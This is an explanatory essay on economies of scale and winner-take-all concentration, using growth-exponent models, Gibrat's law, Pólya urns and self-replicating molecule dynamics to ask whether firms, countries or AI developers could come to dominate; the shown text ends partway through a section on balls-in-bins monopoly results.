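# Economies of scale and winner-take-all concentration in economies and AI development

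## What economies of scale are and why they do not guarantee dominance

A producer has economies of scale when its average cost falls as its output grows. A plant that builds 200,000 cars a year can usually build each one for less than a plant that builds 2,000, since both need a design, a paint shop and a set of presses, and the larger plant spreads that expense over a hundred times as many cars. Economists since the eighteenth century have used the idea to explain why production gathers in big factories and big firms. It also raises the worry that, if size lowers cost and low cost brings growth, the largest firm will pull steadily away from its rivals until it has the whole industry. People make the same argument about companies that develop artificial intelligence, and about countries. A contest is called winner-take-all when a small early lead tends to end with one actor holding nearly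 everything.

Most industries have not become winner-take-all. Large and small firms compete for decades, even where the large ones clearly have lower costs. The argument that economies of scale lead to dominance is therefore incomplete, and finding what it leaves out requires defining its terms carefully.

### The basic terms

Suppose a printer pays $1,000 to set up a job and $2 for each copy. A run of 100 costs $12 a copy, and a run of 1,000 costs $3 a copy. This drop in cost per copy is an economy of scale. Diseconomies of scale are costs that rise faster than size, as when a firm doubles its staff and spends three times as much on coordinating them.

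Increasing returns to scale concern physical quantities instead of money. Suppose a firm produces F(K, L) from K units of capital and L units of labour, then multiplies both inputs by some λ greater than 1. Returns are increasing if F(λK, λL) > λF(K, L), constant if the two sides are equal, and decreasing if the left side is smaller. With F = K^0.6 × L^0.6, for example, doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. If input prices stay the same, increasing returns bring economies of scale, as Morroni (2010) notes in *Overcoming Cournot's dilemma on increasing returns and competition*. The firm in the example pays twice as much for 2.3 times the output, so each unit costs about 13 per cent less. Economies of scale can also occur without increasing returns. A supermarket chain that gets a discount for buying in bulk has a lower average cost even though its F has not changed.

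Who gets the benefit also matters. In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall distinguished internal economies, which depend on a firm's own resources and management, from external economies, which depend on the general development of its industry. If one firm doubles its output and its unit cost falls from $10 to $9 while its rivals' costs stay at $10, the economies are internal. If the whole industry doubles its output and a specialised supplier sets up nearby, lowering every firm's unit cost to $9, the economies are external. When one actor's growth or research benefits its rivals through copying, trade, hiring or publication, the benefit is called a spillover.

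An actor's share is its fraction of the total. If the only two firms in a market have sales of 60 and 40, their shares are 60 and 40 per cent. If both grow by 10 per cent, their sales reach 66 and 44. The gap in sales widens from 20 to 22, but the shares stay the same. This is proportional growth, in which the percentage growth rate does not depend on size, and it is the natural baseline for any claim that large actors are pulling ahead. Dominance means a share that approaches the whole, such as 95 per cent and rising. To get there from 60 per cent, the larger firm must grow at a higher percentage rate than its rival for a long time. If it grows by 10 per cent a year and its rival by 8 per cent, it takes 38 years to raise its share from 60 to 75 per cent.

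Regulators often measure concentration across a whole market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the firms' squared percentage shares. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024) gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which produce a score of 2,600. Scores range from close to zero for a market of many tiny firms to 10,000 for a single seller. US agencies generally regard a score between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderate concentration and anything above that as high. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so 2,500 corresponds to four firms. Akimitsu (2026) interprets the index this way in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, and repeats a warning from the antitrust literature that a high score does not by itself prove market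 power, because it may mean only that efficient firms have won customers.

More important here, the HHI measures concentration at only one moment, so a single score does not show whether concentration is rising. The market with shares of 60 and 40 scores 5,200, far above the threshold for high concentration, but its score will stay the same if both firms grow at the same rate.

### Lower cost and faster growth

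A larger actor comes to dominate only if it grows at a higher percentage rate than its rivals. Lower costs today do not imply faster growth without several further assumptions, although people often confuse the two.

Suppose the firms in the earlier example sell 60 and 40 units. The larger firm makes a unit for $9 and the smaller for $10. The price is $11, and demand grows fast enough to keep it there. The larger firm therefore earns $2 a unit and the smaller $1. Each extra unit of yearly capacity costs $20 to build, so if both firms reinvest everything they earn, the larger grows by 10 per cent a year and the smaller by 5 per cent. The cost advantage has become a growth advantage. If it lasted, the larger firm would have 90 per cent of the market in about 39 years.

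But the larger firm outgrows its rival only if it reinvests enough of its profit. If its owners take half the profit as dividends, it grows by 5 per cent, the same as its rival. The larger firm can also use its cost advantage to cut prices. At a price of $10, the smaller firm earns nothing and stops growing, but the larger firm's growth also falls, to 5 per cent, because it has a dollar less to invest from each sale.

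Price cuts work better if they also bring in the rival's customers, and buyers sometimes have good reasons to keep several suppliers. Morroni gives the example of aircraft, where makers of jet engines and makers of airframes both enjoy large economies of scale in manufacturing, research and marketing. Airframe production has become highly concentrated, but the research Morroni cites describes engine production as intensely competitive, with low concentration and unstable market shares. "Low" is relative, since only a handful of companies make large jet engines. Morroni's explanation is that aircraft manufacturers develop engines jointly with their suppliers and learn something different from each, so they prefer to deal with more than one.

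The advantage also has to persist as the firm grows. Suppose that any firm making 50 units or more can reach a cost of $9. The smaller firm, growing at 5 per cent, passes 50 in five years. By then the larger firm's share has risen from 60 to about 65 per cent, but it stops rising because the two firms now have the same costs and growth rate. To become dominant, the larger firm would need its costs to keep falling as it grew, or its rival to stay too small to reach the same cost.

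A firm also needs more than money to grow. Mahoney (2009) observes in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959) Dynamic Resource-Based Approach* that the economist Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) is about growth and only incidentally about size. A growing firm needs more managers, and the existing managers need time to train them, so even the firm with the lowest costs in its industry can hit a limit on how fast it expands. Penrose also described advantages in growing that bring no lasting advantage in being large. In Morroni's summary, a firm with some unused resource or special competence can expand more cheaply than others, but this advantage disappears once the expansion is complete. For example, a half-empty warehouse makes a new product line cheap to add, but only until the space is filled.

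### How the puzzle arose

Adam Smith argued in *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), that how far people can specialise depends on how many people they can sell to. A nailer who makes 1,000 nails a day, 300 days a year, makes 300,000 a year. Smith wrote that such a nailer could not sell even one day's work in a year in the remote Highlands of Scotland, so nobody there could live by making nails, and every farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. Cheap transport enlarges the market. By Smith's figures, six or eight men in a ship could take 200 tons of goods from London to Leith, the port of Edinburgh, and bring back as much. Doing the same job by road in about the same time took 50 waggons, 100 men and 400 horses.

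In this chapter, Smith compared a village with a great town and the inland country with the coast. He did not ask which producer would end up serving the larger market. The American economist George Stigler spelled out the difficulty in *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951). If specialisation keeps lowering costs as output rises, Stigler argued, a firm gains by expanding or combining until it has driven out its rivals. Either most industries should then be monopolies, or Smith's principle is false or of little significance. Neither option appealed to Stigler, because he saw many important competitive industries and found Smith's example of the Highlanders convincing. By his account, the leading British economists of the nineteenth century, David Ricardo, Nassau Senior and John Stuart Mill, kept the principle of increasing returns for manufacturing and ignored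 the conditions that stable competition requires.

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot had considered the problem in *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), using marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. The printer's marginal cost is $2 however long the run, even though the average cost keeps falling. Under what Cournot called unlimited competition, each producer is too small to affect the price, so he keeps producing as long as the next unit costs less than it sells for. If marginal cost falls as output rises, he has no reason to stop. He would also lose money wherever price and marginal cost met. If the first three units cost $10, $9 and $8, and the price is $8, he spends $27 to make three units and sells them for $24. Cournot concluded that where a profitable plant has falling marginal cost, "the effect of monopoly is not wholly extinct",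 meaning that its output must still be large enough to move the price.

Cournot also treated markets with a few producers, each choosing its output in light of what the others produce. In such a market, a producer can have lower costs than its rivals without growing faster than they do. He imagined two coal mines selling 20,000 and 15,000 hectolitres a year in a stable balance. The mine that sells more could add to its output more cheaply, yet the other stays in business. If the price is $100 minus total output, and one producer's units cost $10 each while the other's cost $25, the two settle at outputs of 35 and 20, giving the lower-cost producer 64 per cent of the market. It has no reason to expand further, because more output would lower the price on everything it already sells.

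Half a century later, Marshall described how an advantage of scale could reinforce itself. An able man gets a footing in a trade. His capital grows, and his credit grows faster. He attracts good subordinates and gives each the work that suits him best. He uses more specialised machines and buys on better terms, each of his products helps to advertise the others, and he can afford to sell at lower and lower prices. Marshall wrote that if this could go on for a hundred years, the man and one or two others like him would divide the whole industry between them.

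Marshall's best-known explanation for why one firm does not take over each industry is that a firm's growth does not last, because the founder is eventually succeeded by people with less energy or less creative talent. He compared firms to trees in a forest, where the tallest get the most light and air but eventually lose vigour and are replaced by younger ones. He also argued that many firms sell mainly to a market of their own, where raising output too quickly lowers the price by more than it lowers the cost, and that some economies are external to the firm, so rivals can benefit from them too.

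In a passage that Morroni quotes, Marshall criticised Cournot for apparently not noticing that his premises imply a monopoly for "whatever firm first gets a good start". The criticism was unfair, because Cournot had himself connected falling costs with monopoly. There is a more serious objection to Marshall's own view that firms, like trees in a forest, decline as their founders age. A company with shareholders can outlive its founder, and Marshall conceded that such companies "often stagnate, but do not readily die". Stigler added that if economies within the firm were as strong as Marshall claimed, a firm might not need continuously brilliant management to reach a monopoly, and could get there quickly by merging with others. The ageing of founders therefore seems too weak to explain why competition survives in so many industries.

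### What a judgement has to settle

Anyone who predicts that a firm, an AI developer or a country will dominate because of its size assumes that every link between size and faster growth will hold. The several questions that follow bear on that assumption. They are ordered for convenience, not according to an established method.

1. Does the larger actor grow at a higher percentage rate, or does it only add more in absolute terms?
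2. Could chance have produced the leader without any advantage of scale?
3. Where does the advantage come from, and at what size does it run out?
4. What became of leading firms in the past that had advantages of the same kind?
5. Do rivals share the benefits, as countries have often shared in one another's growth?
6. What stops large organisations from growing, and would AI remove the obstacle?
7. Is scale in fact concentrating the development of AI?
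8. Could one company or country outgrow the rest of the world?

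## How to tell whether the larger actor grows faster

One equation covers the main ways in which an actor's growth can depend on its size:

dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the actor's size, measured in sales, computing power or whatever else the actors compete over, and dx/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k stands for everything other than size that affects growth, such as the quality of a firm's product or the fraction of income it reinvests. The growth exponent p determines how growth depends on size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, k·x^(p−1).

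When p is 1, growth is proportional, so the percentage rate does not depend on size. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as the actor grows, which is superexponential growth. When p is below 1, the rate falls as the actor grows. For example, if one actor grows at 10 per cent a year, another with the same k that is ten times as large grows at 3.2 per cent when p is 0.5, 10 per cent when p is 1, 12.6 per cent when p is 1.1 and 100 per cent when p is 2.

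### Where the exponent comes from

If an actor grows by reinvesting, p reflects its returns to scale. Let x be the scale of all its inputs. Suppose it produces A·x^p and reinvests a fixed fraction s of that output, and each reinvested unit adds one unit to x. Then dx/dt = sA·x^p, so k = sA and the growth law has the same exponent as production. Constant returns to scale give p = 1, and increasing returns give p > 1.

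The firm described earlier, with F = K^0.6 × L^0.6, has p = 1.2 as long as it expands capital and labour together. If it cannot find more workers, output rises only as K^0.6, and p drops to 0.6. The same technology can give a p above or below 1, depending on which inputs the firm can buy more of. A bulk discount raises p because each reinvested dollar buys more as the firm grows, while p falls if the firm pays out a larger share of its profit as it grows.

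### Two actors at 60 and 40

Suppose two actors have sizes 60 and 40 and the same k. To compare them at later dates, it helps to follow x^(1−p) instead of x. By the chain rule, this quantity changes at the rate (1−p)·x^(−p) · k·x^p, which simplifies to (1−p)·k. Size has cancelled out. The quantity therefore changes at the same speed for both actors, and the gap between them never changes:

x1^(1−p) − x2^(1−p) = constant, for any p other than 1.

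The same result follows from Karev and Koonin's explicit solution for populations of self-copying molecules in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain* (2013).

At p = 2, the gap between the follower's 1/x and the leader's stays constant. With starting sizes of 40 and 60, that gap is 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. When the leader has grown tenfold, to 600, the follower's 1/x is 1/600 + 1/120, or 1/100. The follower has therefore reached 100, and the leader's share is 600 out of 700, or about 86 per cent. At p = 1.1, by the same method, the follower reaches about 361 and the leader's share is about 62.4 per cent. At p = 1, the follower reaches 400 and the leader's share stays at 60 per cent.

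| Growth exponent p | Leader's share after it doubles | After tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56.9% | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 60.7% | 62.4% | 68.9% |
| 1.5 | 63.5% | 74.5% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.7% | 99.8% |

When p is below 1, x^(1−p) grows without limit for both actors while the difference between their two values stays fixed, so the ratio of their sizes converges to 1. The larger actor can still add more in absolute terms. At p = 0.5, after the larger actor has grown tenfold, the sizes are 600 and 532. Its lead has grown from 20 units to 68, even though its share has fallen to 53 per cent.

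When p is above 1, x^(1−p) falls to zero in finite time, and the leader's reaches zero first. The leader's size is then infinite while the follower's is still finite, so the ratio between them diverges. This happens after 1/((p−1)·g) years, where g is the leader's starting annual growth rate. If g is 10 per cent and p is 2, the leader takes nine years to grow tenfold and one more to become infinite, by which time the follower has reached only 120. If p is 1.1, the leader takes a hundred years to become infinite. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the equation must stop holding before then.

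Showing that p is above 1 is not enough to show that one actor will dominate, because the amount of growth remaining matters as much as the exponent. At p = 1.1, the leader would have to grow a millionfold to reach a share of 82 per cent, whereas at p = 2 it passes that share before it has grown tenfold.

A market of constant size can still become more concentrated. Machines wear out and customers leave, so firms have to keep rebuilding, and the growth rates to compare are those before these losses. If both actors lose the same percentage each year, just enough to hold their total at 100, the difference between their growth rates stays the same, and that difference determines how the ratio of their sizes changes. Karev and Koonin prove, for p below 1, that holding the total constant changes only the timing of the shares' path, not the path itself. The algebra is the same above 1. With p =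 2 and a leader that starts by rebuilding or adding 10 per cent of its size a year, the leader's share rises from 60 to 86 per cent in about 19 years while the total stays at 100.

### When one actor is better and not just bigger

Two actors rarely have the same k. When p = 1, size gives no advantage, but an actor with a persistently higher k still ends up dominant. For example, the earlier pair of firms grow by 10 and 5 per cent a year, so the ratio of their sizes doubles about every 15 years, and the leader's share rises from 60 to about 86 per cent in 30 years. The leader reached the same share at p = 2 through scale alone, so a rising share is not enough to tell which mechanism is at work.

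The difference shows if the smaller actor is the better one. Under proportional growth, a follower at 40 that grows by 10 per cent against the leader's 5 catches up in about nine years. Its small size is no handicap. With p above 1 it is, and the follower gains share only if its percentage rate is higher in spite of its size:

k2·x2^(p−1) > k1·x1^(p−1), or k2/k1 > (x1/x2)^(p−1).

For an entrant one tenth the size of the incumbent, the right-hand side is 10^(p−1). At p = 1.1 this is about 1.26, so the entrant must be 26 per cent better. At p = 2 it must be ten times as good. The original follower, at 40 against 60, needs an advantage of only 4 per cent at p = 1.1 and 50 per cent at p = 2. Strongly increasing returns can therefore protect a mediocre incumbent from nearly any rival, while mildly increasing returns offer little protection against a rival with a better product.

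The condition is also a tipping point. An entrant that meets it gains share, which brings it closer in size to the larger actor and makes the condition easier to meet, so it keeps gaining. If the entrant narrowly misses, it falls further behind and the condition becomes harder to meet. On this model, a subsidy or merger that lets a rival meet the condition could permanently reverse the outcome. Under proportional growth, the same one-off boost would shift the shares once but leave the growth rates unchanged.

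When p is below 1, the actors' relative sizes in the long run depend on their quality, k, and not on their starting sizes. Karev and Koonin's solution implies that the ratio of two freely growing actors tends to (k1/k2)^(1/(1−p)). An actor whose k is 10 per cent higher ends with about 55 per cent of the total if p is 0.5, and about 72 per cent if p is 0.9. If its k is twice as high and p is 0.9, the ratio tends to 1,024 to 1. The weaker actor therefore survives under diminishing returns, but its share can be negligible.

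### The same laws among self-copying molecules

Chemists and biologists who study the origin of life have used this equation for decades to work out whether early self-copying molecules would have competed until only one kind was left. *From Replicators to Reproducers* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1997) classifies such molecules and models their growth in three cases. In Karev and Koonin's account, p = 1 leads to survival of the fittest, p above 1 to "survival of the common" and p below 1 to "survival of everybody". In market terms, the best actor wins when p = 1, the biggest wins when p is above 1, and nobody wins when p is below 1.

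Experiments have produced the third case most often. In 1986 the German chemist Günter von Kiedrowski observed it in a short DNA-like molecule that copies itself without enzymes. Meszéna and Szathmáry explain the mechanism in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators* (2001). A new copy tends to stay stuck to the strand that served as its template, and the pair cannot copy anything until it separates. Pairs form when two free strands meet, so in equilibrium the number of pairs is proportional to the square of the number of free strands. When nearly all strands are in pairs, the number of free strands is therefore proportional to the square root of the total. Only free strands copy, so p = 0.5. Chemists call this parabolic growth because the total rises with the square of time.

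*Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017) reports an exponent of about one half in almost all experimentally studied systems. The sample is small, since *Autocatalytic assembly of a chimeric aminoacyl-RNA synthetase ribozyme* (2025) mentions only a handful of self-accelerating reactions relevant to the evolution of biochemistry.

Growth is proportional when an enzyme does the copying. Sol Spiegelman, an American molecular biologist, put RNA from a virus called Qβ into a solution with its copying enzyme and repeatedly moved a sample into fresh solution. The RNA no longer had to infect bacteria, so shorter variants that were copied faster took over. According to Szilágyi and colleagues, the original sequence had disappeared by the fourth transfer, and the final molecules were a fifth as long and were copied 15 times as fast. The successful variants started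 as rare mutants but took over because their growth rate k was higher, as in the case of 10 per cent growth against 5.

The standard model for p above 1 is the hypercycle, which Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed in the 1970s. It is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind speeds up the copying of the next, and the last speeds up the first. A molecule has to meet one of the preceding kind before it can copy itself, so the speed of copying depends on the product of the two concentrations. Doubling both concentrations makes copying four times as fast, so p is 2.

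Eigen and Schuster (1982), in *Stages of Emerging Life*, found that when several hypercycles compete and are about equally common, the one with the highest k wins. After that, even a more efficient newcomer has a "practically zero" chance of replacing it, because the newcomer starts as a few molecules. If the incumbent has a million times as many, the newcomer's k must be more than a million times higher. They called this a "once for ever" decision. Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016), in *Hypercycle*, report the suggestion that such a decision explains why life has a single genetic code.

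Nobody has yet built a true hypercycle in the laboratory. A 2012 experiment produced a network of cooperating RNA fragments, but Szostak and colleagues point out that it did not fit the definition. In the closest recent attempt, Bartus, Wéber and colleagues (2026) added the protein calmodulin to a mixture of self-copying peptides driven by ultraviolet light (*Light‐Driven Competitive Selection in a Protein‐Catalyzed Dissipative Peptide Replication*). The protein sped up the copying, and the peptides competed for places on it. The researchers say this approximates the specific interactions that Eigen had in mind. But they supplied the calmodulin themselves, and it helped many peptides at once, so there was no closed ring in which each molecule produced help for the next.

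In a 1997 interview for Web of Stories, Eigen called the hypercycle "a proven system" because of what happens when a virus such as Qβ infects a bacterium. The virus's RNA carries the instructions for the enzyme that copies it, so the RNA and the enzyme multiply together, and the RNA increases faster than exponentially. This is good evidence that superexponential growth occurs, but weaker evidence for once-for-ever selection, because this hypercycle has only one member (Eigen and Schuster called it a "rather trivial example") and the infection is not a contest between rival hypercycles.

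Szilágyi and colleagues reject the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps the next replicate, as an account of early life because a mutant can accept help from the molecule before it and give none to the molecule after it. If the mutant attracts enough help, it spreads and the whole ring collapses. This has some bearing on incumbents in general, because the ring's size protects it against outside rivals that have to build their own ring, but not against a parasite that grows inside it.

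### Mistakes in measuring the exponent

A short data series can fit almost any exponent. Suppose a firm's growth rate is 10 per cent and p is 1.1. By the time the firm has doubled in size, which takes about seven years, its growth rate should have risen to 10.7 per cent. If its yearly growth typically varies by 5 percentage points around the average, seven observations locate the average only to within about 2 points, which is too imprecise to detect the change. The difference matters because a firm keeps its share if p is 1 but slowly gains share if p is 1.1. Comparing actors of very different sizes is more informative. If p is 1.1 and two firms have the same k, a firm a thousand times larger than the other would grow at twice the percentage rate.

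That condition is hard to check, and with only two actors it is impossible. If firms of sizes 60 and 40 grow at 10 and 5 per cent a year, attributing the whole difference to size implies an exponent of 1 + ln(10/5)/ln(60/40), or about 2.7. At that exponent, the leader would grow at about 500 per cent a year once it was ten times larger. A difference in k, or luck, is usually a more believable explanation. Checking whether each firm's own growth rate has changed with its size helps, because a firm that is merely better should have grown at about the same percentage rate when it was small.

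Even this test can mislead, because conditions change for everyone at once. Meszéna and Szathmáry distinguish two ways that crowding can slow the growth of molecules. If each kind is slowed by crowding from its own kind, rare kinds have an advantage and all of them survive. If crowding by the total population slows every kind equally, rarity brings no advantage and the fittest kind drives out the rest. In both cases each population slows as it grows, so its own history looks much the same. A saturating market works like the second case. All the firms slow down, and anyone who fitted p to a single firm's sales would get a number below 1 and might wrongly expect shares to even out. The opposite error can occur if every actor's growth speeds up with the size of the whole industry, perhaps because of spillovers. Each actor will then appear to have p above 1, even though shares stay the same.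 Judging whether one actor will come to dominate therefore requires estimating p from actors of different sizes at the same date.

Extrapolation causes the largest errors. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues proposed a faster-than-exponential curve for world population, and *A Toy Model Mechanism for Greater-Than-Exponential Human Population Growth* reports that later researchers found similar curves fit about ten thousand years of data quite well. Von Foerster's curve reached infinity in November 2026. The actual population that month was a little over 8 billion, because birth rates had been falling for decades. The same caution applies to arguments that one country could outgrow the rest of the world, such as Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which rely on superexponential growth in national economies. In Eigen's bacterium, the explosive phase lasts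 ten to twelve minutes. Then enzyme production stops, the RNA occupies all the available enzyme, and copying continues at a constant rate, so extrapolating from a correct measurement of p in the first ten minutes would give a badly wrong prediction for the next twenty.

The exponent can also change without any outside limit. Suppose the printer who pays $1,000 to set up a job and $2 a copy sells each copy for $4, and that the business's growth rate is proportional to its profit per copy. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 copies raises the profit per copy from $1 to $1.50, so p is about 1.6. Going from 100,000 to 200,000 copies raises it only from $1.99 to $1.995, so p is barely above 1. A forecast based on the early figures would predict runaway growth for a business that is about to settle into proportional growth.

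Scarcity can also affect whether competitors coexist. In *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, Paczkó and colleagues simulated populations of RNA-like molecules that inhibit their own copying. Most kinds coexisted when the population was large and their copying rates were similar. When the supply of building blocks fell, competition became stronger and the outcome could switch to survival of the fittest.

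Extrapolating to very small sizes is also risky. With p = 0.5, the formula makes an actor's percentage growth rate rise to infinity as its size approaches zero, so nobody can ever be driven out. Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, show that "survival of everybody" depends partly on this artefact. They modelled the pairing of strands directly instead of assuming a power law. In their model, a rare strand seldom meets a partner, so it grows at a fixed percentage rate and dies out if that rate is too low. Only a limited number of kinds can therefore coexist.

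Kovács and colleagues also added a kind whose strands do not pair up after separating, so it grows exponentially. When the total concentration rose, this kind increased by the full amount and the others stayed the same. This could happen even if it copied more slowly than they did. An actor may therefore come to dominate without increasing returns, provided that its rivals have diminishing returns. Suppose the actor at 40 has p = 1, the actor at 60 has p = 0.5, and both start out growing at 10 per cent a year. After 50 years, the actor that started smaller has close to nine-tenths of the total.

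## How chance produces leaders with and without a scale advantage

The growth laws described so far leave out luck, so two firms with the same size and the same k remain equal in size forever. Real firms win contracts they nearly lost, or lose a factory to fire. Luck of this kind can turn a group of identical firms into a few giants and many small survivors. Concentration in an industry is therefore not enough to show that size brings an advantage, and where size does bring one, luck may determine which firm gets it.

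### Random growth when size does not matter

The French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931 that a firm's percentage growth in any year is random, with the same odds for firms of every size. Economists call this Gibrat's law, and it amounts to proportional growth (p = 1) with chance added.

A firm's size after many years is its starting size multiplied by each year's growth factor. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. If the yearly changes are independent, the sum's distribution approaches a bell curve whose variance rises in proportion to the number of years. Firm sizes then follow a lognormal distribution, with many small firms and a tail of large ones that lengthens over time.

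Suppose thousands of firms start out equal, and each firm's annual growth varies randomly around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the logarithm of its size. In about two years out of three, a firm's growth is within about 20 percentage points of the average. After 25 years, the largest 1 per cent of firms have about 9 per cent of all sales. After 100 years they have about 37 per cent, even though no firm was better than another or gained from its size.

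Today's largest firms must have grown much faster than other firms to become so large, so their past growth doesn't show whether size helps a firm grow. Testing that requires measuring firms' size first and then their growth over the following years.

Under Gibrat's law alone, the spread in firm sizes never stops widening. The American economist Herbert Simon showed in 1955 how the arrival of new firms can produce a stable pattern. In his model, customers arrive one at a time. Each goes to a new firm with probability α, and otherwise joins an existing firm with probability proportional to its size. When the market has N customers, a firm with x of them gains an average of (1−α)·x/N customers from the next arrival. A firm founded when the market had M customers therefore grows to about (N/M)^(1−α) customers. The firms larger than this are mostly those founded earlier, of which there are about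 αM. Eliminating M shows that the number of firms with more than x customers is proportional to x^(−1/(1−α)), a power law.

If one customer in ten goes to a new firm, the power is about −1.11. Each existing firm also loses, on average, about 7 per cent of its share every time the market doubles, so a share of 60 per cent falls to about 56 per cent. A firm that holds its share through a long period of heavy entry does better than Simon's model predicts.

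### What the data on firms show

*U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (Axtell, 2001) used census tabulations of about 5.5 million US firms in 1997. Of these, 14,903 had between 365 and 1,093 employees, 4,909 were about three times that size, and 1,657 were about nine times that size. Each tripling in size cut the number of firms to roughly a third. This pattern is Zipf's law, in which the chance that a firm has more than s employees is inversely proportional to s, or s to the power of −1. Axtell estimated a power of −1.008 using employees and −1.039 using revenue. In Simon's model, the power approaches −1 as the entry of new firms becomes rare.

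Earlier researchers had found a lognormal distribution instead, but they used a database of publicly traded companies. It covered fewer than 11,000 firms, with 4,605 employees on average, and missed nearly all the small ones.

Zipf's law is consistent with proportional growth, but other processes also produce it, so the distribution of firm sizes at one date cannot settle whether larger firms have an advantage. Axtell objected that random-growth models contain no economic variables, and pointed to his 1999 model, which produces the same distribution from firms with local increasing returns. In *Firm Sizes* (2006), he compared actual firms with a standard random-growth model and found that their sizes fluctuated quite differently from the model's.

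A more direct test follows the same firms over time and estimates

ln(x_next / x_now) = a + b·ln(x_now) + error.

Gibrat's law implies that b is zero. Under the growth law dx/dt = k·x^p, b is approximately g·(p−1), where g is the typical growth rate. If firms grow by about 10 per cent a year and p is 1.1, b is only 0.01. With the yearly variation assumed above and a realistic spread of firm sizes, an estimate of b from one year's data on 100 firms has a standard error of about 0.01, which is too large to distinguish an exponent of 1.1 from proportional growth.

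A subtler problem is that the estimate of p depends on how the researcher counts failed firms. Suppose every firm either grows by 30 per cent or shrinks by 20 per cent, with equal odds, and small firms that shrink have to close while large ones survive. Large firms then grow by 5 per cent on average. If the researcher leaves out the closed firms, the remaining small firms have all grown by 30 per cent, so p appears to be well below 1. If the researcher instead counts each closure as a loss of 100 per cent, the small firms' average falls to −35 per cent and p appears to be above 1.

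The tests reviewed in *Gibrat's Legacy* (Sutton, 1997) do not support the strict law, because among surviving firms percentage growth tends to fall as size rises. But the pattern varies. In Britain in the 1950s, large firms grew significantly faster than small ones in percentage terms. Small service firms in the Netherlands have followed Gibrat's law more closely than those in Italy. Resende and Cardoso (2012) found that the sizes of Brazilian franchises were broadly consistent with the law, with moderate departures in some years among firms at least five years old. This evidence makes a strong general advantage of size unlikely, although an average over a whole economy could conceal a few industries where p is above 1.

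Gibrat's law also implies that the growth of large firms is as erratic as that of small ones. If a firm were instead a collection of independent customers, their ups and downs would partly cancel, and a firm 100 times larger would have percentage fluctuations a tenth as large. Real firms fall between these two cases. Amaral (2001) reports that the spread of growth rates depends on size as a power law, both for firms and for national economies, and *Mandelbrot, Financial Markets and the Origins of "Econophysics"* (2026) describes the spread as shrinking with size much more slowly than it would if fluctuations were independent. *The Growth of Business Firms* (2007) reports that extreme years are also more common than a bell curve implies. Leaders are therefore more exposed to luck than the independent-customer model predicts.

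### When customers are drawn to larger firms

Suppose two firms compete for customers who arrive one at a time and never leave. Each firm attracts the next customer with probability proportional to n^p, where n is the number of customers it already has. If the firms have 60 and 40 customers, the larger one gets the next customer with probability 60 per cent when p is 1 and 69 per cent when p is 2 (3,600/(3,600 + 1,600)).

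Mathematicians call this a balls-in-bins model, with customers as balls and firms as bins. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, showed that the model's average behaviour approximately follows dx/dy = (x/y)^p, where x and y are the two firms' sizes. Dividing one firm's growth law by the other's gives the same equation, so p means the same thing here as in the growth law.

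When p is below 1, the shares approach equality, but one firm can still lead for a very long time, so a long lead is weak evidence of increasing returns. Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, explains that if p is between 0.5 and 1, one firm eventually takes a lead that it never loses, although the lead becomes negligible as a fraction of the market. If p is 0.5 or less, the lead keeps changing hands, but the first change can take a long time. At p = 0.25, the number of new customers needed before a clearly smaller firm overtakes grows as the cube of the starting number, so a market that starts with 1,000 customers might need something like a billion more.

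When p is 1, the model is the Pólya urn, which Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya introduced in 1923. Market shares settle at a random level. If two firms start with one customer each and two more customers arrive, the chance that both join the first firm is 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both join the second is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for an even split. However many customers arrive, every possible division is equally likely. One of the two firms therefore ends up with more than 90 per cent of the market about one time in five, without any advantage of scale.

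Chance has nearly all its effect early. If each firm starts with ten customers, the final share usually lies between about 39 and 61 per cent, and if each starts with thousands, the share hardly changes. This stability depends on customers choosing separately. *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback* (Sidorova, 2018) compares two ways customers might arrive in groups. If the members of each group choose independently, neither firm's share approaches 100 per cent when p is 1. If each group goes to a single firm, and every group is as large as, say, a tenth of the existing market, one firm is certain to end up with nearly the whole market. Luck alone can therefore make one firm dominant in a market with a few enormous contracts.

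When p is above 1, one firm is certain to become dominant, and after some point every new customer joins it. Mathematicians call this monopoly, although the loser keeps the customers it already has. Khanin and Khanin, in *A probabilistic model for establishment of neuron polarity*, arrived at the same model while studying how a young nerve cell turns one of several similar outgrowths into its axon, the long fibre that carries signals away. They assumed that longer outgrowths are more likely to grow, and found that with an exponent above 1, one outgrowth pulls ahead and the rest stop growing.

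### Why the loser stops growing

The theorem covers any rule in which a firm with j customers attracts the next one with probability proportional to some function f(j). Monopoly is certain if the infinite sum

1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + …

is finite, and impossible if it is infinite. With f(j) = j^p, the sum is finite exactly when p is above 1.

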